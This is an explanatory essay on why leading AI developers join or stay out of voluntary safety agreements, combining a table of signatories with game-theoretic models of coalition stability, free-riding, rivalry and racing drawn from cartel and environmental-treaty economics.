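# Why some leading AI developers join safety coalitions while others abstain

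## The safety coalitions AI developers have formed, and who is in them

Since July 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made a series of voluntary joint promises about safety. Governments organized most of these agreements: the White House in 2023 and 2026, Britain and South Korea in 2024, and the European Union in 2025. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google have joined all of them, while most of their rivals have joined some but not others.

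Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, has rejected one agreement and signed another. In July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the EU's code of practice for AI models. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," Kaplan said, as reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet). Fourteen months later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a safety accord at the White House, and he seems to have written much of it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also circulated the draft, and Politico, citing five people familiar with the meeting, described him as the accord's chief architect. Neither general opposition to joint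 safety promises nor general support for them is likely to explain both decisions, so the explanation has to lie partly in the agreements themselves and in what each one requires of a particular company or offers it.

A safety coalition here means a group of AI developers that accept the same voluntary safety commitments or join the same safety body. A frontier developer is a company whose AI models are among the most capable.

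Most frontier developers also have their own safety policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which each company writes and can revise on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that twelve include provisions for updating them. In a joint commitment, several companies sign the same text, so each can weigh its own restraint against what its rivals have promised, and the others can see if one withdraws. The two overlap in practice, since a joint commitment may consist largely of a promise by each company to publish its own policy.

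A law differs from both because it binds companies that never agreed to it, and a regulator can punish those that break it. No coalition described here has that power over its members. Brandie Nonnecke, who directs the CITRIS Policy Lab at UC Berkeley, said in *AI companies promised the White House to self regulate one year* that without comprehensive federal legislation, the most the United States can do is demand that companies follow through. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

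### Five coalitions

The Biden administration announced the White House commitments on 21 July 2023 with seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, to guard unreleased models against theft and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content (AGORA, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023, an archived copy of the official fact sheet). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined a year after the first group (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*,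 2024).

The White House text includes a promise to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit for discussion and joint work on AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. No government convenes it, and companies join an organisation, which may bring benefits, whereas in other coalitions they endorse a text.

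Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that Britain and South Korea convened in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" (UK Government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

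The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the AI Act, an EU law that applies to them whether or not they sign the code. Signatories agree to document their models, keep a copyright policy and, if their models are among the most advanced, manage the large-scale risks those models pose. Each commitment has its own chapter, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists one company, Elon Musk's xAI, that signed only the chapter on safety and security.

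President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to control and monitor their frontier models and to have auditors and a board committee check the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

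### Who signed what

The table shows each major developer's position. "Signed" means that the company was among the first signatories or, for the EU code, that it signed all three chapters. A date means that the company joined later. The EU column follows the Commission's list as of April 2026. In the Forum column, a company marked "not a founder" may have joined since.

| Developer | White House commitments (July 2023) | Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) | EU code of practice (July 2025) | White House accord (September 2026) |
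|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Founder | Signed | Signed | No |
| Amazon | Signed | 2024 | Signed | Signed | No |
| Meta | Signed | 2024 | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | No | Not a founder | Signed | In part: safety and security chapter | Signed |
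| Nvidia | September 2023 | Not a founder | February 2025 | No | Signed |
| Mistral (France) | No | Not a founder | Signed | Signed | No |
| Zhipu (China) | No | Not a founder | Signed | No | No |
| MiniMax, 01.AI (China) | No | Not a founder | February 2025 | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot (China) | No | Not a founder | No | No | No |

The Seoul commitments have the widest reach. They are the only one of the five agreements with Chinese signatories, though three of the best-known Chinese developers have not signed.

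The last two columns are more puzzling. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but not the EU code. Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord. If companies differed only in how willing they are to make safety promises, and agreements only in how hard they are to accept, any company that accepted the harder agreement would also accept the easier one. Since that didn't happen, at least one of these agreements must suit some companies and put off others for reasons particular to those companies.

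Not every "No" reflects a decision to stay out. The Biden White House described its signatories as leading US companies, although one of them, Cohere, is Canadian. Mistral and the Chinese developers may therefore have a "No" in the first column only because nobody asked them to sign. The EU code is open to any provider of general-purpose models, and signing requires a form and an email. A "No" there is better evidence of a choice, at least for a company that offers such models in Europe.

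A holdout is a developer that stays out of a coalition it was able and invited to join, or one where its membership would matter. Meta is clearly a holdout from the EU code. DeepSeek is a holdout from the Seoul commitments, whether or not anyone invited it, because a pact on frontier safety is weaker without a developer of its standing.

### Why staying out can pay

The usual economic explanation for holdouts starts from the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Clean air is the standard example, and some of AI developers' safety work is also a public good. If one company spends months making sure that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, it makes people everywhere safer. It also protects its competitors, which would also face the public anger and hurried legislation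 after an attack.

A developer free-rides when it benefits from other developers' safety work without contributing its own. If it releases a model without months of testing, it still gets most of the protection that its rivals' care provides, and it reaches the market sooner. Each company can reason this way, and if all of them do, they end up with less safety than each would have been willing to contribute to if the others had too.

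Safety is only partly a public good, though. Customers pay for models that do not leak their data or delete their files, so a developer can profit from that kind of reliability without a coalition. The free-riding argument applies only to safety work that mostly benefits outsiders, and people disagree about how much of safety work that is.

Holdouts and free-riders are not always the same companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 accord, but both have published safety policies with rules on how often to evaluate their models, which is close to some of the signatories' promises. A company can also free-ride by signing and then doing nothing.

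### Joining, complying and depth

That last possibility is a reason to separate three questions that public debate tends to conflate: who joins, who complies, and how much the terms require.

Governments expected signatories of the Seoul commitments to have their safety frameworks ready for the Paris summit in February 2025. Ten months later, 12 of the 20 signatories had published one, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. These include all three Chinese signatories, so the agreement's international reach has so far consisted mostly of signatures. Publication is also the easiest promise to check, and a published framework is weak evidence that a developer would abandon a model that crossed one of its own thresholds.

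Meta has not signed the code but still has to meet the AI Act's obligations. It can do so by other means, though it will face closer inspection.

The third question is how deep a commitment is, meaning how far it makes members do what they would not have done anyway. Suppose that signatories promise four weeks of safety testing before each release. The promise has no depth for a developer that already tests for four weeks, but a developer that now tests for one week would have to add three more. That difference is reason enough to expect the two companies to decide differently about signing, even if they care equally about safety.

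An agreement's depth, meaning how much it changes what a company does, is hard to measure because nobody observes what the company would have done without it. Strict wording is a poor guide. In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, but each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and one that sets them high enough may never have to stop anything. In the 2023 White House text, promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than the best model the company had at the time, which excluded every product already on the market.

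Companies' existing practices give a somewhat better indication of how much the 2026 accord changes their behaviour. Deutscher (2026) observed in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies behind the accord had already adopted several of its measures when they signed. Those measures required almost no change at the time, though they could have more effect later if the accord stops a company from dropping a practice that has become expensive. High compliance with them would be unsurprising and would provide little evidence that the coalition had changed anyone's behaviour.

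### Why counting companies misleads

A safety coalition's coverage, the share of frontier AI capability it includes, matters more than the number of companies in it, though announcements usually lead with the number of companies.

Suppose six developers hold 35, 25, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent of frontier capability. A coalition of the four smallest includes two thirds of the companies and covers 40 percent of frontier capability (20 + 10 + 5 + 5). A coalition of the four largest has the same number of members and covers 90 percent. A coalition of only the two largest has half as many members and covers 60 percent.

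How much a single holdout matters depends on its size. If five of the six developers sign, coverage is 95 percent when the holdout is one of the smallest, but 65 percent when it is the largest.

The shares in this example are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on because benchmark scores, computing power and numbers of users would each rank the companies differently. Nvidia is hard to rank by any of these measures, since it mainly designs chips and its importance to AI goes far beyond the models it trains. Shares also change, so a coalition can lose coverage without losing a member if an outsider catches up. A membership list that looked nearly complete in 2023 may have large gaps three years later.

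Even without exact shares, the EU code shows the difference between headcount and coverage. It had 28 full signatories in April 2026. Six of them appear in the table above, and few of the other 22 would count as frontier developers by any measure; the Commission says that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers. Meta's signature would have raised the total by one, so its refusal looks trivial by headcount. The 2026 accord has about a fifth as many signatories as the code, but its coverage may well be as high, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in both and the accord adds Meta.

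## When a voluntary coalition can hold together without an enforcer

Free-riding explains why a developer might stay out of a safety coalition, but not why any developer joins, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done five times in a row. Economists studying cartels met the same puzzle, and their answer depends on the size of the group. A company that leaves a coalition damages it and suffers part of the damage itself. In a small coalition, that loss can outweigh what the company gains by leaving, but in a large one it usually doesn't. A coalition is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer, if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

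### Two tests from the economics of cartels

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to raise the price. Firms outside the cartel sell at the same high price without holding anything back, so they earn more than the members do. The economist George Stigler had noticed this in 1950: the promoter of a merger, Stigler wrote, gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

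It seems to follow that every member should quit. But a firm that quits also produces more, which pushes the price down for everyone, including itself. A member deciding whether to leave should therefore ignore what outsiders earn today and ask what it would earn as an outsider once it had gone. Let M(k) be what each member earns when the coalition has k members, and O(k) what each outsider earns. The coalition is stable if it passes two tests:

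- Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1). No member gains by leaving, given that its departure shrinks the coalition by one.
- External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1). No outsider gains by joining, given that its arrival enlarges the coalition by one.

With a finite number of identical firms, at least one cartel size always passes both tests. The proof starts with a single member and adds outsiders one at a time for as long as the next one gains by joining. The process stops at the latest when every firm is in, and once it stops, no outsider wants to join. No member wants to leave either, because the last firm to join gained by joining and all the firms are identical. The result fails with infinitely many tiny firms because no single departure moves the price, so every member would leave. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, three is the only stable size in any industry with at least four firms.

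### From cartels to treaties to AI

Countries that negotiate environmental treaties are in a similar position, because no court can force a state to sign and cleaner air benefits both signatories and non-signatories. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, applied the stability tests to these treaties. Carraro and Siniscalco found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

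AI developers face a version of the same problem. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses responsible development this way, and *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) does the same for preparations for safeguard failures.

Companies differ from states in how they can cooperate. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, cautioned that when cooperation between firms is legal, they can put it in a contract that a court can enforce, and when it is illegal, they may be unable to negotiate openly at all. The theory of self-enforcing coalitions therefore fits AI developers' existing voluntary promises better than it fits the full range of agreements they could make.

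### Six developers

A small numerical example, which later sections extend, illustrates the tests. Six identical developers each choose an amount of safety effort, q. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every developer, whoever supplies it. Supplying q units costs q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. If the six supply Q units in total, a developer who supplies q of them earns Q − q²/2.

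A developer acting alone adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that developer, which happens at q = 1. The members of a coalition choose the effort that is best for them jointly. With k members, each unit is worth k to the group, so each member supplies k. Total effort is then k² from the members plus 6 − k from the outsiders, which gives

M(k) = k² + 6 − k − k²/2 = k²/2 − k + 6

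O(k) = k² + 6 − k − 1/2 = k² − k + 5.5

| Members | Each member supplies | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member that left would earn | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.5 | – | 33 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 42 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 57 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 | 93 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | – | 25.5 | 108 |

The largest stable coalition has three developers. Each member earns 7.5 and would earn the same by leaving, so it has no reason to leave. In a coalition of four, each member earns 10 but would earn 11.5 by leaving. A coalition of two is also stable, but only because an outsider would earn 7.5 whether or not it joined. If developers join when it makes no difference to them, as economists usually assume, a third developer will join the pair.

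The limit is three because a member of any larger coalition gains more by leaving than it loses. A developer that leaves a coalition of k cuts its effort from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. But it loses 2(k − 1) units of safety: k − 1 because it supplies less itself, and another k − 1 because each of the remaining members supplies one unit less in the smaller group. At k = 3, the saving and the loss are both 4. At k = 6, the saving is 17.5 and the loss is 10. The comparison doesn't depend on the total number of developers, so the limit would still be three if there were sixty.

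Each of the six developers would earn 18 in a full coalition, compared with 5.5 with no coalition, so the full coalition easily meets the condition that Carraro and Siniscalco call profitability. It is still unstable, because a developer that leaves earns 25.5, while the remaining five drop to 13.5 each. The stable coalition of three raises the total payoff from 33 to 57, whereas a full coalition would raise it to 108. That is 24 of a possible gain of 75, or 32 percent. Most of the 24 goes to the three holdouts, who gain 6 each, while the members gain 2 each.

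The share of the possible gain that a coalition captures depends heavily on how many developers there are. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, works through the same game with ten countries. Three of them sign, which raises total benefits from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise them to 200,000, so the treaty captures about 12 percent of the gain. With four players, a coalition of three would capture two thirds. Frontier developers therefore have an advantage over climate negotiators, because there are few of them.

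The coalition in this example has three members because of the particular costs and benefits assumed, so it doesn't explain why three companies have joined every coalition so far. When Barrett tried other formulas, the stable size ranged from zero to every country involved. More generally, identical companies, equally concerned about safety, can end up on opposite sides. Each would prefer to stay out while others join, but if too few join, an outsider does better by joining. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A developer gains in this game if it can convince its rivals that it will never sign.

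### Why the widest coalitions may add the least

Some treaties do include almost every country. Barrett explained them in 1998 with a simpler game, in which each party either acts or does nothing. He concluded that full cooperation among many parties can sustain itself only when the total gain from cooperating is small.

Suppose there are six developers, and each one that acts lowers its own payoff by c but raises every developer's payoff, including its own, by 1. If c is greater than 1, no developer acts alone. A coalition of k members gains by acting only if k is greater than c, and the stable coalition is the smallest one that meets this condition. If a member left it, the others would no longer gain by acting and would stop, so the leaver would lose everything the coalition had provided. In a larger coalition, a member can leave while the others keep acting, so someone will leave.

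If c is 1.5, two developers are enough to sustain a coalition. Each of them earns 0.5 and each of the other four earns 2, for a total of 9 out of a possible 27. If c is 5.5, a coalition needs all six developers. Each earns 0.5, for a total of 3, which is the most that cooperation could have produced but a third of the total from the two-member coalition.

Without an enforcer, members stay in a coalition only if the others can credibly threaten to cut back when someone leaves. The others will cut back sharply only if cooperation was barely worthwhile to begin with. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members would hurt themselves by stopping, so they carry on. Everyone can foresee this, so a member can safely leave. A larger coalition is even harder to hold together, because one departure among many barely changes what the rest want to do.

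Barrett's main real-world example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which nearly every country has joined. Banning those chemicals had enormous benefits, but they were so large relative to the cost that every industrial country had reason to act on its own, and acting together added only a modest gain. (The treaty also includes the threat of trade restrictions against countries that don't join.) Similarly, a coalition to promote an AI safety practice could easily sign up the whole industry if every developer would adopt the practice anyway to protect its own customers.

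A long list of signatories is therefore ambiguous evidence of cooperation. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity. Barrett observed in an FAO report that near-universal signature of the biodiversity convention could mean either that it achieved nearly full cooperation or that it only recorded what countries would have done without it. The twenty signatures on the Seoul commitments can be read in the same two ways.

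### Unequal developers and separate coalitions

Real developers differ in size, wealth and concern about the risks. These differences make it easier to see who would join, because some developers have more to gain than others, but they can also mean that more than one coalition could be stable. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, reported that numerical simulations with unequal countries mostly confirmed the results for identical ones.

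Inequality between two parties can also prevent an agreement that would raise their combined payoff. Suppose that in the six-developer game one company values each unit of safety at 2 while the others value it at 1. Alone, it supplies 2 units. If it forms a coalition with one of the others and they do what is best for the pair, each supplies 3 and total safety rises by 3 units. The more concerned company gains 6 from the added safety and its costs rise by 2.5, for a net gain of 3.5. Its partner gains 3 but its costs rise by 4, for a net loss of 1. The partner will refuse unless the first company compensates it with something worth at least 1, and the first company can give up to 3.5 without ending up worse off. Such payments can enlarge a coalition, as Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993, but an expanded coalition requires some form of commitment from its members, which a self-enforcing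 agreement lacks.

Differences in members' motives may help a coalition more than differences in their size. Upadhyay (2025) ran an experiment in which players varied in how much they cared about whoever earned the least. When players could form a coalition before contributing, they sorted themselves by preference, and contributions rose. A coalition of AI developers could work the same way if it let the companies most willing to spend on safety find each other.

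The basic game also allows only one coalition. If the three outsiders in the six-developer game formed a second one, each of the six developers would supply 3 units and earn 13.5, for a total of 81. A member that left its trio would also earn 13.5, so both coalitions would hold, and together they would capture 64 percent of the possible gain, twice as much as one trio. VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions* similarly reported that a second agreement makes a noticeable difference when there are few players but very little when there are many. American and Chinese developers are the obvious candidates for separate coalitions, but the existing coalitions mostly add new promises among the same companies rather than organizing the ones left out.

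### What happens after a member leaves

In the basic game, a developer that leaves expects the others to reduce their effort but stay together. Carraro and Siniscalco discussed two alternatives to this expectation, and both allow larger coalitions in the six-developer game.

The simplest threat is that the whole coalition collapses when anyone leaves. A member of the full coalition would then earn 18 by staying and 5.5 by leaving, so it would stay. But the five remaining members would have to carry out the threat, each earning 5.5 instead of the 13.5 they could earn by continuing. A written rule that suspends the agreement if membership falls below a certain number might make the threat more believable.

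Developers may instead be farsighted, meaning that they consider all the departures that would follow their own. If five of the six are members, they get 13.5 each. A short-sighted member leaves because it expects to get 17.5 as an outsider to a coalition of four. A farsighted member stays because it sees that another member would then leave the coalition of four, three would remain, and it would end up with only 11.5. A coalition of five therefore holds. A coalition of six still does not, because a developer that leaves can count on the other five to stay together and will get 25.5. With five members the total is 93, which is 80 percent of the possible gain. This large improvement depends on every member working out the same chain of departures and trusting the others to have done so too.

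Repetition looks even more promising at first, because AI developers release new models several times a year and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose that all six supply 6 units in every round, and that all would go back to supplying 1 forever if anyone cheated. A developer that cheats by supplying 1 while the others supply 6 earns 30.5 instead of 18 in that round, then 5.5 instead of 18 in every later round. It gains 12.5 once and loses 12.5 in each round after that, so cheating brings no net gain as long as the developer values next round's earnings at least half as much as this round's. The FAO report derived the same threshold of one half for any number of countries.

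Whether AI developers meet that threshold depends on whether they expect the race to end. Askell and colleagues pointed out that much discussion of AI races assumes a finish line, while developers may be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In a perpetual race, the other developers can always respond to a breach in the next round, but a company that expects the next generation of models to settle the contest has little reason to care about later punishment.

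However, this punishment would leave all six companies earning 5.5 forever when they could start again and earn 18. They would have an incentive to forgive the cheater and renegotiate, and a would-be cheater knows this. Barrett's 1998 paper therefore considers only punishments that the other parties would actually want to carry out. The best of these is proportionate. The cheater cooperates for a while as the others hold back, and then everyone resumes cooperating. In the act-or-don't-act game above, this sustains full cooperation among at most 1 + c developers, which is two when c is 1.5 and six when c is 5.5, exactly as in the single-decision game. Repeated play therefore doesn't sustain a coalition that is both large and valuable unless companies can bind themselves never to renegotiate.

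### What people do in the laboratory

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had people play a game of this kind for small sums of money. They played in groups of ten, with payoffs that had the same shape as those in the six-developer game. Each player decided, without seeing the others' choices, whether to join a coalition. A purely self-interested player would contribute 5 units, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 50.

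When the rules required members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, theory predicted three members. Few players joined, and the group did only slightly better than with no coalition. The experimenters then relaxed the rule so that members had to count only half of the benefit their contributions brought to other members. Theory predicted that membership would rise to six, but no additional players joined.

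In another version of the game, each coalition member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. More players joined, and contributions rose substantially. The follow-up paper *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014) again found that more players joined under this rule, though voluntary coalitions still did worse than groups in which everyone had to take part.

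People seem more willing to accept terms they helped set. Meta's record fits this fairly well. It refused to sign a European code that independent experts had drafted, but signed an American accord that its chief executive had helped write. One company is weak evidence, though, and the two texts also differ in what they require.

Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, varied group size. Each player received 10 units and could keep them or put them into a common pool, which grew by a factor of 2.4 before everyone shared it equally. Players could volunteer to commit all 10 units, at a cost of 1 unit. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered and voted on whether to go ahead, and a single "no" stopped the plan. If everyone committed, each player earned 23 units instead of 10.

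Players often formed such a binding arrangement in groups of four, but almost never in groups of eight or twelve. In the larger groups, everyone was very rarely willing to join, so the result usually depended on whether the volunteers would proceed without the last one or two players. Most volunteers would. In a group of four, three committed members would still earn 17 each, although the free-rider would earn 28. But a small minority objected strongly to being taken advantage of, and larger coalitions were more likely to include at least one such person. If one player in ten objects, the chance that a coalition has no objectors is 73 percent with three volunteers and 31 percent with eleven.

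AI coalitions have mostly avoided this problem because they don't need unanimity. The White House accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon. Resentment of free-riders could still matter in a coalition whose members must all approve each step.

Some experiments support a more optimistic view of voluntary coalitions. In *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, coalitions grew when the public good was worth more, the opposite of what Barrett's theory implies. In *Voluntary Partnerships For Equally Sharing Contribution Costs*, Buso, Di Cagno and colleagues let contributors form partnerships that split the cost equally, and contributions rose significantly from round to round. It still seems fairly well established that voluntary coalitions usually leave some players out, but less so that they shrink as the stakes rise. Experiments with students playing for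 small sums can't settle how companies will behave with billions at risk.

### The participation condition

A developer's decision to join involves more than safety and its cost. The participation condition is the requirement that a developer be better off inside the coalition than outside it. Written as a sum, a developer joins if

extra safety + club benefits + penalties avoided > cost of compliance + advantage handed to rivals + cost of disclosure

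Extra safety means only the safety that the developer's own membership adds, including any additional effort it prompts from others. Protection the developer would have without joining doesn't count, which is why free-riding is tempting. Club benefits are benefits that can be withheld from outsiders, such as shared intelligence about threats. Penalties avoided include closer attention from regulators. The developer weighs these gains against the cost of complying with the agreement, the business that moves to less careful competitors, and whatever it loses by revealing how it builds and tests its models.

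The five conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would favour cooperation fit into this sum. Three raise the value of extra safety: large shared gains from cooperation, large shared losses if it fails, and trust, since a promise from an unreliable partner is worth less. The other two concern the advantage that rivals gain from a company's restraint. Cooperation is easier when a company loses little if others fail to reciprocate, and when a company that takes advantage of the others gains little.

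The six-developer game includes only extra safety and the cost of compliance. The third developer to join adds safety worth 4 at an extra cost of 4. The fourth adds safety worth 6 at an extra cost of 7.5, and the sixth adds safety worth 10 at an extra cost of 17.5, a shortfall of 7.5. To hold all six together, club benefits and avoided penalties would have to be worth at least 7.5 to each developer, after subtracting what it loses to rivals and through disclosure.

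The condition covers joining a coalition but not complying with its rules. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argued that joining is the harder problem because the worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, so a response severe enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating. This argument assumes that other members can detect cheating, which is doubtful for work inside a private laboratory.

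## What a leading developer loses to rivals who stay outside

Like a country that fits filters to its power stations, an AI developer that holds back a model for two months of testing pays for a benefit that others get for free. But the developer can also lose business to a rival that releases straight away. Customers who want the strongest model buy it from the rival, researchers who want to work on it may move there, and the rival can spend the extra revenue on training its next model. This is the advantage handed to rivals in the participation condition. The six-developer game has so far left it out, and adding even a very small amount is enough to break up the coalition of three.

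### A little rivalry breaks the coalition

Suppose that each member loses r for every outsider, and each outsider gains r for every member. With k members there are 6 − k outsiders, so the payoffs become

M(k) = k²/2 − k + 6 − r(6 − k)

O(k) = k² − k + 5.5 + rk

With no coalition, everyone still earns 5.5. The outsiders gain exactly what the members lose, so the total for all six developers is unchanged, but members now have more reason to leave. A member that leaves stops losing r to each outsider and starts gaining r from each remaining member. Since there are five other developers, leaving is worth an extra 5r whatever the size of the coalition. Without r, a member of the coalition of three saved exactly as much by leaving as it lost, so any r above zero makes leaving the better choice.

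A coalition of two is slightly more stable. If one member leaves, the coalition ends, so the leaver has no remaining members to take customers from. Each member of a pair earns 6 − 4r and would earn 5.5 without the coalition, so the pair survives as long as r is no more than 0.125, and no coalition survives above that.

| Members | Gain from leaving, r = 0 | Gain from leaving, r = 0.1 | Gain from leaving, r = 0.5 |
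|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 10 |

An r of 0.125 is only an eighth of what one unit of safety is worth to a developer. Unlike in the basic game, the number of developers also matters. With sixty developers, a coalition of two would face 58 outsiders and would break up once r exceeded about 0.009.

Rivalry can, oddly, enlarge a coalition of farsighted developers, who think through the departures that would follow their own. Without rivalry, the coalition stopped at five members. When r is 0.1, all six developers stay, because one that leaves can expect one more to leave and the other four to stay, which would give it 17.9, while staying earns it 18. That difference is far too small to rely on, but it shows how sensitive predictions about farsighted companies are to small changes in the payoffs.

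OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept joining coalitions although they compete fiercely with one another and with outsiders. One explanation is that the terms have been so light that members lose no sales by accepting them. Another is that members get something in return that the game-theoretic model leaves out.

For some companies, r may also be small or even negative, because restraint can attract people as well as drive them away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had persuaded them to choose Anthropic. Amodei wrote that after a few recruits did this, other companies became much more interested in that practice. If careful developers win staff and customers from careless ones, larger coalitions can hold, with four members at an r of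 −0.3 and all six at −1.5. However, Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the same essay says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead, which suggests that the net effect has often been a loss.

### When the winner takes a prize

A fixed r describes a steady loss of business. If the first company to reach some level of AI wins a prize much larger than its ordinary income, even a short delay could cost far more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race of this kind between two developers.

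In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or skips them. Precautions cost money and slow the developer from speed v to speed 1. Two developers split each round's market income in proportion to their speeds, so at v = 2 a careless developer takes two thirds of it when competing with a careful one. The first to finish wins the prize, and they share it if they tie. Skipping precautions carries a probability p of a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's winnings.

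When the prize is large, two careful developers earn more than two careless ones if p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But if developers imitate whoever is doing better, caution spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v). This second threshold is higher because a careful developer that meets a careless one wins none of the prize. If carelessness doubles a developer's speed, the thresholds are 50 and 83 percent. When p is between the thresholds, carelessness spreads even though both developers would be better off if both were careful. The gap is still wide when the speed advantage is only 20 percent, with thresholds of 17 and 72 percent.

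These are very high probabilities of disaster, but racing can be harmful at lower ones too. In the model, a disaster harms only the careless developer that causes it. An accident with a powerful AI system would also hurt people who had no share in the prize, so the public would want caution at much lower risks than the developers would.

### Leaders, followers and the kind of rule

The developers in that race are identical, so it doesn't show whether a leader or a follower has more reason to stay out of a coalition. The leader often has more to lose from delay, because it can charge a premium for having the best model and loses a month of that premium for each month it waits. A follower sells partly on price. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).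 Customers who choose a model because it's cheap are less likely to leave if its successor is a month late.

Suppose the leader and one partner form a coalition in the six-developer game. The leader loses 0.2 to each outsider, while the partner, which has few customers to lose, loses only 0.02 to each. The leader then earns 5.2 and the partner 5.92. Since the leader would earn 5.5 alone, it leaves unless its partner gives it something worth at least 0.3. The partner could give up to 0.42 without being worse off than it would be alone, but companies that compete for the same customers seldom pay each other to stay in a safety agreement, and competition authorities might object if they did.

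The leader's interest changes when its closest rivals are also in the coalition and the rule slows everyone equally. If one member is six months ahead of another and both agree to develop AI at three quarters of their full speed, the follower needs eight months to reach the leader's present position, so the rule lengthens the lead. A ceiling on capability can erase the lead. If members agree not to train anything more capable than the leader's current model for a year, the follower catches up after six months.

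So a leader has reason to accept a speed limit that binds its main competitors, and to resist a ceiling or a rule its strongest competitor can ignore. A follower would rather have a ceiling than a speed limit that keeps it behind. An outsider running at full speed gains on both the leader and the follower under either rule.

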